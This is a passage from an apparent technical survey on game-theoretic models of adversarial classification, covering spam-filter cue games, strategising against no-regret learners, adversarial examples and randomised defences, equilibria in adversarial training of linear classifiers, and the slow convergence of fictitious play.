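Zrnic and colleagues also proved that, in a logistic regression model where only people with negative labels can manipulate their features, neither side does worse when those people lead than when they follow. They ran simulations with 100 artificial data points, in which the slower player moved 50,000 times and the faster one moved 200 times between each of those moves. When the limit on manipulation, B, was 2, both sides did better with the manipulators leading if 10% or 50% of people had positive labels,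 but the two equilibria coincided at 90%. When B was 1, they coincided at every share. A second set of simulations, which penalized manipulation instead of limiting it, gave similar results, and the difference between the equilibria shrank as the penalty rose.

These simulations support the theory but don't show that real players would settle in a useful amount of time. If the slower player moved once a week, 50,000 moves would take about 960 years.

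Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides prefer to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, and in the extreme neither would ever update.

### Speed in the cue game

In a zero-sum game, moving second is never worse than moving first, so each side has a reason to respond faster. A filter that commits to one cue catches nothing, but one that can always respond at once catches at least 0.6.

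In practice both sides take time. Suppose the spammer needs time a to respond to a new filter and the defender needs time d to respond to a new disguise. The filter catches 0.9 for a period a, nothing for a period d, 0.6 for another a and nothing for another d. The average catch rate is

(0.9a + 0.6a)/(2a + 2d) = 0.75a/(a + d)

If the two are equally fast, the catch rate is 0.375, the same as in the four-step cycle. A defender who retrains in one day against a spammer who needs six catches 0.64 of the spam, or 0.11 if the speeds are reversed. The catch rate equals the equilibrium value of 0.36 when a/(a + d) is 0.48, so a defender who is only a little slower than the spammer would do better to randomise.

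A very fast defender can end the cycle. If a is more than four times d, the formula gives more than 0.6, and the spammer would do better to stop responding and hide A permanently. The defender then has the filter watch B, which catches 0.6 of the spam, and has no reason to change it. The spammer could still gain at first by hiding B instead, but knows the filter would catch up too quickly to make the switch worthwhile.

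### Playing against a known update rule

That spammer benefits from knowing how the defender updates. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much a player gains from such knowledge. One player, the learner, uses a no-regret rule, so its average payoff ends up at least about as high as the best fixed action would have earned. The other, the optimizer, knows the learner uses such a rule and plans ahead.

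The optimizer can always get almost its Stackelberg value, the payoff it would get by publicly committing to its best mixed strategy. It only has to play that strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has a single best reply. Any other reply costs the learner a fixed amount, and a no-regret learner can afford such mistakes in only a vanishing share of rounds. (This assumes that the learner has no redundant action, one for which some mix of the others would always do at least as well.)

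In some games the optimizer can do better still, as in this one. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, just above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value here is 0. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner nearly always picks the action with the best total so far, as many common no-regret rules do. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds, and the learner settles on Left. Then the optimizer switches to Bottom. Left's total soon falls below Right's, which is 0, so the learner moves to Right and the optimizer gets 2 per round. Middle would now give the learner 1 per round, but its total starts 500 points behind Right's and catches up only at the end. Over the whole game, the optimizer averages about 1 per round. The learner has no regret, since neither Middle nor Right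 would have earned more than 0 if played throughout.

The optimizer has used the first half to build a misleading record. The same trick could in principle work against a classifier that weights all past data equally, even though old data also help prevent cycles.

The extra gain disappears in a zero-sum game. In the cue game, the best fixed cue catches at least 0.36 of the spam over any long period, and a no-regret filter does almost as well. So the spammer cannot hold the long-run catch rate noticeably below 0.36, however it orders its moves. In other games, a guaranteed minimum payoff for the learner does not limit the optimizer's payoff, because the optimizer can gain without the learner losing.

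But ordinary retraining isn't a no-regret rule. If the filter doesn't randomise, a spammer who can predict each update can still get every message through, even when the defender fits the filter to the whole history. A randomised no-regret filter removes the advantage of predicting updates.

Outside zero-sum games, a learner can protect itself with a stricter rule called no swap regret, which requires that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The learner in the example breaks this rule, because it would have earned nearly 500 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner that has only two actions.

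An optimizer who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to find the right commitment by playing. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which this takes a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions if the learner picks the action with the best total payoff so far, but only polynomial if the learner has no swap regret. With more than one learner, the optimizer may also get less than its Stackelberg value, as in a two-learner example in *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), so a bank whose applicants all learn separately can't count on the two-player guarantee.

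## Image classifiers under small perturbations

Disguising a spam message usually weakens its sales pitch, but an attacker may give up nothing to fool an image classifier. Changing every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice can make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. They usually model the attack with a limit on the size of the change instead of a penalty for it, so the attacker may move each input by a distance of up to ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common limit lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

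Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat this as a zero-sum game with two classes, positive and negative. The defender picks a classifier h. The attacker, who knows h, picks a rule φ that moves each input according to its true label. The payoff is

R(h, φ) = share of the altered inputs that h mislabels

The attacker wants R to be high and the defender wants it to be low. Both have infinitely many pure strategies, so Nash's 1950 theorem doesn't guarantee even a mixed equilibrium.

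### Two bell curves

Pinot and colleagues illustrate the game with inputs that are single numbers. Suppose the positive and negative classes are equally common, and their inputs follow bell curves centred on 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Without an attack, the best classifier puts its boundary at 0 and mislabels 16% of inputs. Let ε be 0.5.

If changes carry no penalty, the attacker loses nothing by moving every positive input 0.5 to the left and every negative input 0.5 to the right. The curves are then centred on 0.5 and −0.5, and errors rise to 31%. The best boundary is still 0, so neither side can gain by changing strategy and the game has a pure equilibrium. Pinot and colleagues consider this equilibrium trivial because it depends on an attacker who makes pointless changes, such as moving a positive input from 3 to 2.5, where the classifier still labels it correctly.

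They therefore charge the attacker a small penalty:

attacker's payoff = R(h, φ) − λ · Ω(φ)

Ω is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance moved, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Now the attacker moves an input only if this will change its label. With the boundary at 0, that means positive inputs between 0 and 0.5 and negative inputs between −0.5 and 0. The attack clears all the positive inputs out of the strip from 0 to 0.5, so everything left there is negative. The defender's best response is to label that strip negative and, for the same reason, to label the strip from −0.5 to 0 positive. The attacker then has a new best response:

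| Classifier | Attack | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 | None | 16% |
| Boundary at 0 | Best response to this classifier | 31% |
| Strips relabelled | Same attack as in the row above | 7% |
| Strips relabelled | Best response to this classifier | 50% |

The proof that no pure equilibrium exists works the same way in any number of dimensions. A best attack moves the positive inputs out of the zone just inside the positive side of the boundary. A best classifier labels a zone positive only if positive inputs are at least as common there as negative ones. No pair of pure strategies can meet both conditions. If the attacker is penalized for how far it moves inputs, it moves them only as far as the boundary, but this still empties the zone.

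The argument applies only when the classifier has a decision boundary. If positive is the more likely label for every possible input, a classifier that labels everything positive has no boundary and is stable, because the attacker can't change any of its answers.

When λ is very small, the trivial equilibrium almost holds. With λ at 0.01 and Ω counting the share of inputs moved, the attacker in the example gains less than 0.01 by giving up pointless changes. But if the attacker does give them up, the defender can cut its errors by 24 percentage points by relabelling the strips, and the two start responding to each other's changes.

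Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, which alternates between attacking the current model and fitting the model to the attacks, can never give a perfect defence, because a different attack will be optimal after each fit. A defender can still commit to a good classifier. In the example, the boundary at 0 keeps the error rate to at most 31% against any attack within the limit. A defender who relabels the strips loses that guarantee and gets an error rate of 7% only until the attacker responds.

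### When attacks are free

The equilibrium that Pinot and colleagues set aside is not peculiar to symmetrical bell curves. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that a pure equilibrium exists whenever changes within the limit are free and the defender can label any region of the input space either way. (Their theorem covers ordinary numerical inputs and other spaces that have a midpoint property.)

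A formula from earlier work shows how low the defender can get the error rate when the two classes are equally common:

lowest error rate under attack = ½ · (1 − D)

D is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart when each positive input is paired with a negative one. The attacker can move both inputs in any other pair to the point halfway between them, where any classifier must mislabel one of the two. In the bell-curve example, D is about 0.38, which gives an error rate of 31%, so no other classifier has a better guarantee than the boundary at 0. Pydi and Jog extend the formula to classes of unequal size.

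Researchers had defined error under attack in several ways that differed in what the attacker could do, and one common definition can be mathematically meaningless when the classifier's regions are complicated enough. Pydi and Jog show when the definitions agree, and note that a lack of rigour had led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

Training programs minimise a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, and *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) describes a similar theorem for such losses.

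Even when the attacker faces no penalty for changing inputs, an equilibrium may be hard to reach by retraining. An attacker who moves only the inputs that will cross the boundary does just as much damage as one who moves everything, and the defender's best response to that attack is again to relabel the strips. The two strategies are stable only if the attacker keeps making changes that bring no benefit. A real defender also can't label every region freely, because a given network architecture can represent only some classifiers.

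### Randomising on both sides

A defender limited to a few classifiers can benefit from randomising between them. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three points. Half the inputs are labelled negative and lie at 0. The other half are labelled positive and split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, one that labels an input positive if it is below −½ and another that does so if it is above ½.

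If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker can make it wrong about every input. If the defender instead picks one of the two by a coin toss for each input, the attacker can still move all the positive inputs to 0, where both classifiers label them negative. But the attacker must move a negative input to either −1 or 1, and each move fools only one classifier, so it works half the time. The error rate falls from 1 to ¾. If the attacker always moved negative inputs to 1, the defender could use only the first classifier and reduce the error rate to ½. The attacker prevents this by tossing a coin too, and then neither side can gain by changing strategy.

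Meunier and colleagues generalise this to a game in which both sides may randomise and the only restriction on the attacker is the distance limit. They prove that there is no duality gap: the lowest average loss that the defender can guarantee is the same as the highest average loss that the attacker can guarantee. In the cue game, randomising closed a gap between catch rates of 0 and 0.6. The proof makes these assumptions about the loss:

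- It is never negative and never exceeds some fixed maximum.
- It is measurable, a technical condition that makes averages well defined.
- For each classifier, it is upper semicontinuous in the input, so it may drop suddenly as the input moves away from a point but can't jump up.

The input space must also be complete and separable, and its closed balls must be compact. The space of images represented as lists of numbers meets these requirements. Counting errors satisfies the conditions on the loss if the classifier's score changes continuously with the input and a score on the boundary counts as an error.

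Under these assumptions, the attacker always has an optimal mixed strategy and the defender has strategies arbitrarily close to optimal, so approximate mixed equilibria always exist. An exact one exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers, or if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss can't drop suddenly as the classifier's parameters move away from a point. When the loss counts errors, that last condition can fail for a neural network, because a tiny change in its weights may correct a borderline error. The theorem then guarantees only approximate equilibria.

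### Whether the defender has to randomise

The defender doesn't necessarily need a mixture when there is no gap. In the three-point example, a third classifier that labels everything negative misclassifies only half the inputs, whatever the attacker does. The mixture's error rate is ¾, so mixing was useful only because the defender was limited to two classifiers.

The same is true of any two-class game with free attacks if the defender can label every region at will. If a mixture labels x positive with probability p(x), the defender could instead choose a threshold t between 0 and 1 and label x positive whenever p(x) is above t. Suppose the highest value of p the attacker can reach from a certain negative input is 0.7. The attack then works 70% of the time against the mixture, and it works against the 70% of thresholds that are below 0.7. The same reasoning applies to positive inputs, so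 the mixture's error rate equals the average error rate over all thresholds, and at least one threshold must do at least as well as the mixture. In the three-point example, thresholds below ½ have an error rate of 1 and higher ones have an error rate of ½, which average to ¾.

A fixed threshold takes more computation than randomising, because the defender has to run every model in the mixture on each input to calculate p(x), whereas a defender who randomises runs only one.

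Some defences randomise by adding noise to each input instead of choosing between models. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can draw a moderate number of noise patterns in advance, reuse them for every input, and with high probability get a deterministic classifier whose performance under attack is closely related to that of the randomised one. One reason to remove the randomness is that in critical decisions the same input should always get the same label.

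With the penalty λ, the defender again has a reason to randomise. Pinot and colleagues take any classifier h₁, use it with probability α, and otherwise use h₂, the defender's best response to the attack on h₁. In the bell-curve example, h₁ has its boundary at 0 and h₂ has the relabelled strips. They prove that the mixture does better than h₁ alone if α is below 1 and above both λ and 1 − λ.

Suppose Ω counts the share of inputs moved, λ is 0.1 and α is 0.95. Moving a positive input from 0.3 to −0.2 always makes h₁ label it negative, but h₂ labels that point positive, so the attack works only 95% of the time against the mixture. The mixture also exposes some inputs that are safe under h₁ alone. The attacker could move a positive input from 0.7 to 0.4, where h₂ labels it negative, but the defender uses h₂ only 5% of the time, so the attack isn't worth the penalty of 0.1.

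The theorem guarantees little when the penalty for changing an input is small. The success rate of the attack on the input at 0.3 falls by 1 − α, which must be less than λ. If λ is 0, no α meets this condition.

### Finding a mixture

Meunier and colleagues also give an algorithm for choosing the best probabilities for a fixed list of classifiers. In each round, it finds an attack on the current mixture and shifts probability away from the classifiers that did badly. With exact attacks and two classifiers, their bound guarantees an error rate within 0.01 of the best after about 80,000 rounds. Finding an exact attack is also usually NP-hard, so they propose a smoothed version of the problem that is easier to solve.

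Meunier and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with ten randomly chosen linear classifiers. The best mixture did strictly better than the best single classifier once ε was above 2, where each cluster of data had a standard deviation of 1. On CIFAR-10, they trained neural networks and adjusted the mixture's probabilities at the same time, without a guarantee. The mixtures beat ordinary adversarial training by a little over one percentage point, but took about four times as long to train with two models and twelve times as long with four. Each result was the better of two runs, and they say it is difficult to draw precise conclusions from the results.

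Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, come closer to a training method that provably settles. The defender keeps a small set of models, improving each one and giving more weight to those with lower losses. The attacker responds to the average of all the defender's past mixtures, much as in fictitious play. Xie and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of this process converges to a mixed equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after time T. The proof covers only this continuous-time version, which the actual program approximates using discrete steps, a limited number of models and approximate attacks.

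### Mixing thresholds

A defender may also need to randomise when the game is not zero-sum and the attacker has no distance limit. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, the defender chooses randomly among threshold rules, and a detected attacker keeps the reward but incurs a fixed penalty. This assumption fits a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it.

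Suppose such an app can earn 2, 4 or 7, depending on how aggressively it behaves, and its owner loses 10 in future earnings if the store detects it. One app in five is malicious. Among honest apps, 80% behave like the first type, 15% like the second and 5% like the third, and flagging an honest app costs the store 10. At equilibrium:

| Behaviour | Store flags it | Attacker chooses it | Attacker's average payoff |
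|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 2 | 0% | 20% | 2 |
| Earns 4 | 20% | 60% | 2 |
| Earns 7 | 50% | 20% | 2 |

The store can produce these rates with three threshold rules. It flags nothing half the time, only the most profitable behaviour 30% of the time, and the two most profitable behaviours 20% of the time. The chance of detection rises with profit just fast enough to cancel the extra reward. The attacker chooses the second behaviour three times as often as the third, the same ratio as among honest apps, so the benefit of flagging either behaviour equals the cost of the false alarms.

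This balance would not hold if a store used one fixed threshold, because attackers would choose the most profitable behaviour below it. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also finds that the best defence randomises over thresholds.

Randomising can also make a classifier harder to copy. Vorobeychik and Li consider a defender with two classifiers and an attacker who tries to imitate the defence from its past answers. The defender wants the attacker to imitate it badly, but also wants to make few classification errors itself. It should either use each classifier half the time or always use the more accurate one. If both goals count equally, the even split is best whenever the share of inputs on which the classifiers disagree exceeds the difference between their error rates.

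In the wider set of models, the defender randomises evenly between two classifiers against targeted attacks but typically uses only the better one against indiscriminate attacks. In the email experiments, randomising hindered imitation less when the defender had more training data. The two classifiers probably became more alike as they improved, so switching between them caused the attacker fewer errors.

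### A gain that disappeared

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a defence for image classifiers. They adversarially trained one network, attacked it, and trained a second network on the resulting images. The defence used the first network 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value changing by up to 8, they reported these accuracies:

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, under attack |
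|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Mixture of two networks | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The attack used in the test had access to both networks and their probabilities, and ran for five times as many steps as the one used in training. The paper also cautions that the mixture has no proven guarantee and that better attacks are often found later.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, built mixtures by the same procedure and found that the gain came from a weakness in the test. The first test attacked the average loss of the two networks, which can push an input in a direction that fools neither. Suppose an input is 0.9 away from one classifier's boundary if it moves east and 0.9 away from the other's if it moves north. An attacker who can move the input by at most 1 can fool either classifier by going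 straight towards its boundary. A move of length 1 to the north-east covers only 0.71 in each direction, so it fools neither.

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack that takes account of the separate classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with the usual limit, it gave these accuracies for five types of network:

| Network | Single adversarially trained model | Mixture, earlier test | Mixture, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
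| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

The mixtures did worse than the single model in every case, and the pattern was the same on three other image collections. In the earlier test, mixtures had done best when they used the first network about 90% of the time. If the second network were wrong about every attacked image, a ResNet-20 mixture would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 45.7%, or about 41%, which is close to the new test's result. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, using the first network alone was always best.

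They found an even larger drop with three networks trained by another method to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly labelled about 87% of images designed to fool one of the others, but attacks on the network itself completely compromised it. An equal mixture of the three scored 43% in the earlier kind of test and 15% in the new one.

The results don't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the second classifier is an exact best response and that the attacker is penalized for each change. The experiments used a trained network instead of an exact best response and did not penalize changes within the limit. In 2023, Xie and colleagues still described the original gain as a significant improvement. The same objection may apply to the gain of just over one point that Meunier and colleagues reported, since they also used an established attack adapted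 to mixtures.

### The record of published defences

Many other image defences have failed in the same way. Dbouk and Shanbhag recount that in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated most of the defences proposed at the time, including some that relied on randomness. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though most of the designers had already tried attacks adapted to their defence. Their result shows that a defence can pass peer review and withstand its designers' own adapted attacks but still fail against someone else's, though it doesn't give a failure rate for all published defences.

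In game terms, a test with a fixed attack reverses the order of moves. The designer knows the attack and looks for a defence that does well against it, which makes the defender the follower. After release, the attacker studies the defence and becomes the follower instead. For any classifier h and any attack φ that the tester happens to use,

error against φ ≤ error against the best attack on h

The difference can grow as the designer fits the defence more closely to φ. In the bell-curve example, the classifier with relabelled strips has an error rate of 7% against the attack it was fitted to, but 50% against the best attack. The boundary at 0 has an error rate of 31% against the first of these attacks, but it is the better defence.

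Adapting the attack to each new defence restores the right order, but the tester may still not find the best attack. Testing by attack therefore gives only a lower bound on the true error rate. Pinot and colleagues adapted their attack, but their estimate for the mixture was still too optimistic.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the limit can change the label of a particular input. Dbouk and Shanbhag call for certified versions of randomised ensembles for this reason. The main example of a certified defence is randomised smoothing, which repeatedly adds random noise to the input and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. Its guarantee covers changes up to a certain size, measured as straight-line distance.

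Adversarial training has no such proof, but in 2022 Dbouk and Shanbhag described it as the strongest empirical defence and one that had held up over time. It generates new attacks against the current model throughout training, so it comes closer than most defences to preparing for an attacker who moves second. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's CIFAR-10 tests, the adversarially trained networks still mislabelled roughly half the attacked images at the usual perturbation limit.

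## A linear classifier that reverses itself in adversarial training

Adversarial training has outlasted most defences for image classifiers, but in a large network the exchange between attack and refitting is too complicated to follow step by step. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues study this exchange in a linear classifier, where the attacker's best response has an exact formula (*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, 2023). They prove that the attacker and the classifier can keep responding to each other forever, even though the game has a pure equilibrium.

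### Features that an attack can turn around

Each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and a list of features x_i. The classifier gives each feature a weight w_i, adds up the weighted features to get w·x, and predicts the sign of the total. The defender minimises the loss of a support vector machine:

average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) + (λ/2) · |w|²

The first part is zero for an input on the correct side by a margin of at least 1, and rises steadily as the margin falls below 1. The second part penalizes large weights. The attacker can move every feature of every input by up to ε without penalty and tries to maximize the loss, so the game is zero-sum.

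Balcan and colleagues assume that feature i averages μ_i among positive inputs and −μ_i among negative ones, and that the features are independent given the label. They call a feature non-robust if the size of μ_i is at most ε, because the attacker can then move its average to zero or past it. All other features are robust. For example, if ε is 0.02, a feature with μ_i = 0.01 is non-robust.

This definition uses only averages. A feature that has the same average in both classes but varies much more in one counts as non-robust, even though the attacker may be unable to hide the difference in spread.

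### Why the weight changes sign

The attacker's best response is to move each feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight. The size of the shift is the same for every input, so each class moves as a block. For positive inputs and a feature with an average of 0.01, one round looks like this when ε is 0.02:

| Weight before the attack | Shift | Average after the attack | Weight after refitting |
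|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative or zero |
| Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive or zero |

The last column needs a proof, since a feature that misleads a classifier on average might conceivably still be useful. Suppose the refitted classifier in the first row gave the feature a positive weight v. The feature would then add an average of −0.01v to y w·x in both classes. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing the feature's contribution with its average doesn't increase the expected loss. This step needs the independence assumption, as otherwise variation in the feature might cancel mistakes caused by other features. Replacing the negative average with zero doesn't increase the loss either. The defender could therefore drop the feature without increasing the expected loss, and doing so would remove the penalty of (λ/2)v². So a positive v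 can't have been the best weight, and the same argument rules out a negative weight in the second row.

The attack depends only on the signs of the weights, so there are finitely many possible attacks, and each has exactly one best classifier. If each player always plays its exact best response, training must eventually either stop or return to an earlier classifier and repeat from there. It can stop only if every non-robust feature has a weight of zero. But the attacker has no reason to move a feature that the classifier ignores, so the next classifier trains on the unaltered feature, which is informative again.

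Balcan and colleagues prove that adversarial training never converges on data with a single robust feature that predicts the label correctly with probability p and many non-robust features that are each weakly informative. The result requires both the number of non-robust features and the penalty λ to be large enough. Like the 2004 spam filter, the classifier learns only from the latest attack.

### The equilibrium that retraining misses

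The attacker can stop the reversals by moving each non-robust feature just far enough to bring its average to zero, while still moving the robust features by the full ε. In the table's example, the shift would be −0.01 instead of −0.02. The argument about wasted penalty now applies in both directions, so the best classifier gives every non-robust feature a weight of exactly zero. The attacker can't do better against this classifier, because moving a feature it ignores changes nothing, so the two strategies form a pure equilibrium.

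Balcan and colleagues had to construct this equilibrium explicitly because the usual existence theorems don't apply. Those theorems require the function a player maximises to be concave, but the attacker here maximises a convex loss.

Only one classifier can appear in an equilibrium of this game. Equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so if two equilibria had different classifiers, both classifiers would be best responses to the same attack. This is impossible because the penalty on weights ensures that each attack has only one best response.

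Adversarial training would never generate the equilibrium attack, because its worst-case formula moves a feature by ε if the feature's weight is nonzero and leaves it unchanged if the weight is zero. When the equilibrium classifier ignores a feature, every shift of that feature is equally good for the attacker. The equilibrium attack's choice of shift matters only because it gives the defender no reason to start using the feature. The spammer's 60:40 mix in the cue game serves the same purpose by making both cues equally good for the defender.

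Pinot and colleagues proved that no pure equilibrium exists when attackers are penalized for needless changes. This equilibrium is consistent with their result because needless changes carry no penalty here, as in the trivial equilibrium of the bell-curve game. If shifting an ignored feature carried even a tiny penalty, the attacker would stop shifting it, and the defender would start using the feature again. The defender's guarantee doesn't depend on the needless changes, however, because the equilibrium classifier also has the lowest possible loss under the worst attack.

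### Solving for the classifier directly

The defender can find this classifier without alternating at all. Since the worst attack has a formula, the defender can put it into the loss and minimise the result:

average of max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε · |w|₁) + (λ/2) · |w|²

Here |w|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and ε · |w|₁ is the most an attack can reduce any input's margin. Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training and prove that it, too, assigns zero weight to non-robust features.

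They compared the two methods on synthetic data with one feature that matched the label 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features. Each weak feature followed a bell curve with an average of 0.01 or −0.01, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker could move each feature by 0.02. After training on 10,000 inputs, the classifiers had these accuracies:

| Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, under attack |
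|---|---|---|
| Alternating attack and refitting | 100% | 0% |
| Direct solution | 70% | 70% |

The figures for performance under attack are more trustworthy than most of those for image networks, because one can calculate how far each input is from a linear classifier's boundary. The result therefore doesn't depend on finding a good attack.

Together, the 2,000 weak features predict the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can shift each of them by twice its average and so reverse their combined prediction. The direct solution relies on the one robust feature, which matches the label 70% of the time with or without an attack.

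The 100% is harder to explain. If all the weak features' weights reversed together, the classifier would mislabel nearly every unaltered input in alternate rounds. But the trained model gave larger weights to its positive features than to its negative ones. The table of shifts suggests a reason. The attack leaves a feature with an average of 0.03 if its weight is negative and −0.01 if its weight is positive, so the evidence for a positive weight is three times as strong as the evidence for a negative one.

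The weights of the alternating model kept fluctuating from round to round. These data don't meet the paper's sufficient condition for non-convergence for any value of λ, so non-convergence is probably more common than the theorem guarantees.

The second experiment trained a linear classifier to tell 0 from 1 in handwritten digits from MNIST. Pixels aren't independent, so the theory doesn't strictly apply. The attacker could change each pixel by 64 on a scale of 255, and each round consisted of a new attack followed by five small adjustments to the weights. By round 10, the direct method was about 80% accurate under attack, compared with about 20% for the alternating method. The alternating model's weights also changed almost three times as much per round.

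At a limit of 96, the direct method's accuracy under attack was around 50% and the alternating method's was 0%. Both were 0% at a limit of 128, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

### Why a single step almost closes the gap

When Balcan and colleagues made only one adjustment per round instead of five, the two methods did about equally well. A second adjustment lowered the alternating method's accuracy under attack by 10 percentage points, and a third lowered it by almost 20 in total. They call the result with one step surprising, but it follows from the slopes of the two losses. For an input that contributes to the loss, the slopes with respect to w_i are:

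- alternating method: −y x_i + ε × (sign of w_i when the attacker last moved)
- direct method: −y x_i + ε × (sign of w_i now)

Right after an attack, the two signs are the same, so both methods take the same first step. They differ only once a weight has crossed zero. For a weak feature with an average of 0.01 and a small positive weight, both slopes average −0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01, which lowers the weight. After the weight passes zero, the direct method's slope changes to −0.01 − 0.02 = −0.03 and pushes the weight back up. The alternating method still uses the old attack, so its slope stays at 0.01 and the weight keeps falling. With enough steps, it reaches the full best response, which has the wrong sign.

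This limits what the paper implies about adversarial training in practice. Adversarial training of an image network usually generates a new attack for every batch and then takes one training step, so it is closer to the direct method than to the alternating one. A spam filter that a provider refits completely once a month is closer to the alternating method.

Keeping every past attack in the training data, including repeats, should also help. The example feature would average −0.01 in some of the stored attacks and 0.03 in others. If its overall average were above zero, the weight would be positive and the next attack would lower the average; if it were below zero, the next attack would raise it. The overall average would therefore approach zero, and the weight would shrink as it did. About three-quarters of the stored attacks would then be ones that push the feature down.

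### Small steps around an equilibrium

Small steps work in the classifier game because the attacker responds fully to each one. They can fail when both players move gradually. In the simplest example, one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the first pays the second xy. The only equilibrium is for both to pick 0. Suppose they start at x = 1 and y = 0, and each moves in the direction that improves its own payoff, by 0.1 times the slope. The results depend on how they take their steps:

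| Rule | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both step at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | 1.02 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.61 |

When the classifier and attacker step at once, their joint move is at a right angle to the line back to the equilibrium. By Pythagoras, each joint move multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so 50 moves multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it.

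The extragradient method, which Brückner and colleagues used to train their Nash filters, turns each step slightly towards the equilibrium because it uses the slopes at a trial point where both players have moved. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.9901. The optimistic method achieves nearly the same effect with less computation by using twice the current slope minus the previous one.

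*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves the general version for games of this type. (Generative adversarial networks are pairs of models in which one produces artificial data and the other tries to detect it.) When the players step simultaneously, their distance from the equilibrium grows geometrically. When they take turns, they stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but never reach it, although the average of all their past positions approaches it. With the extragradient method and small enough steps, the players themselves converge to the equilibrium at a geometric rate.

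### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, in which each player responds to all of the other's past moves, began around 1950 as Brown's method for calculating equilibria. Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium in every zero-sum game.

In the cue game, suppose the filter first watches A while the spammer hides B, and a player who is indifferent keeps its last choice. The filter then watches one cue for a while before switching to the other:

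| Cue watched | Rounds in a row | Share of all rounds so far spent on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.00 |
| B | 9 | 0.25 |
| A | 11 | 0.61 |
| B | 23 | 0.30 |
| A | 22 | 0.53 |

The share swings around its equilibrium value of 0.4 and the swings get smaller, but the filter never settles. A longer record takes longer to overturn, so the filter relies on each cue for longer as the game goes on, and the spammer can exploit it throughout.

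The averages can also take extremely long to converge. Robinson's argument gives a bound on the distance from equilibrium that shrinks like t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds, where m and n are the numbers of actions available to the two players. With ten actions each, reducing this bound by a factor of 10 takes 10^18 times as many rounds. In 1959 Karlin conjectured that the distance always shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2), in which case 100 times as many rounds would be enough for the same reduction.

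Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted the conjecture for the case where ties between best responses can be broken in whichever way slows convergence most. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, showed that convergence can be slow even without unlucky tie-breaking. In Wang's game, each player has ten actions, no ties occur after the first step, and fictitious play converges no faster than t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct a game for any whole number k from 2 upwards in which each player has (k + 1)² − 5 actions and the convergence rate is t^(−1/k). When k is 10, each player has 116 actions, and getting ten times closer to equilibrium takes 10 billion times as many rounds.

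These games are special constructions, and spam filters may converge much faster. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), researchers have proved Karlin's rate for a generalised version of rock-paper-scissors and for games whose nonzero payoffs all lie on the diagonal of the payoff table. The cue game is a diagonal game once its columns are swapped. In continuous time, where players adjust constantly instead of once per round, fictitious play converges at the faster rate of 1/t in any zero-sum game.

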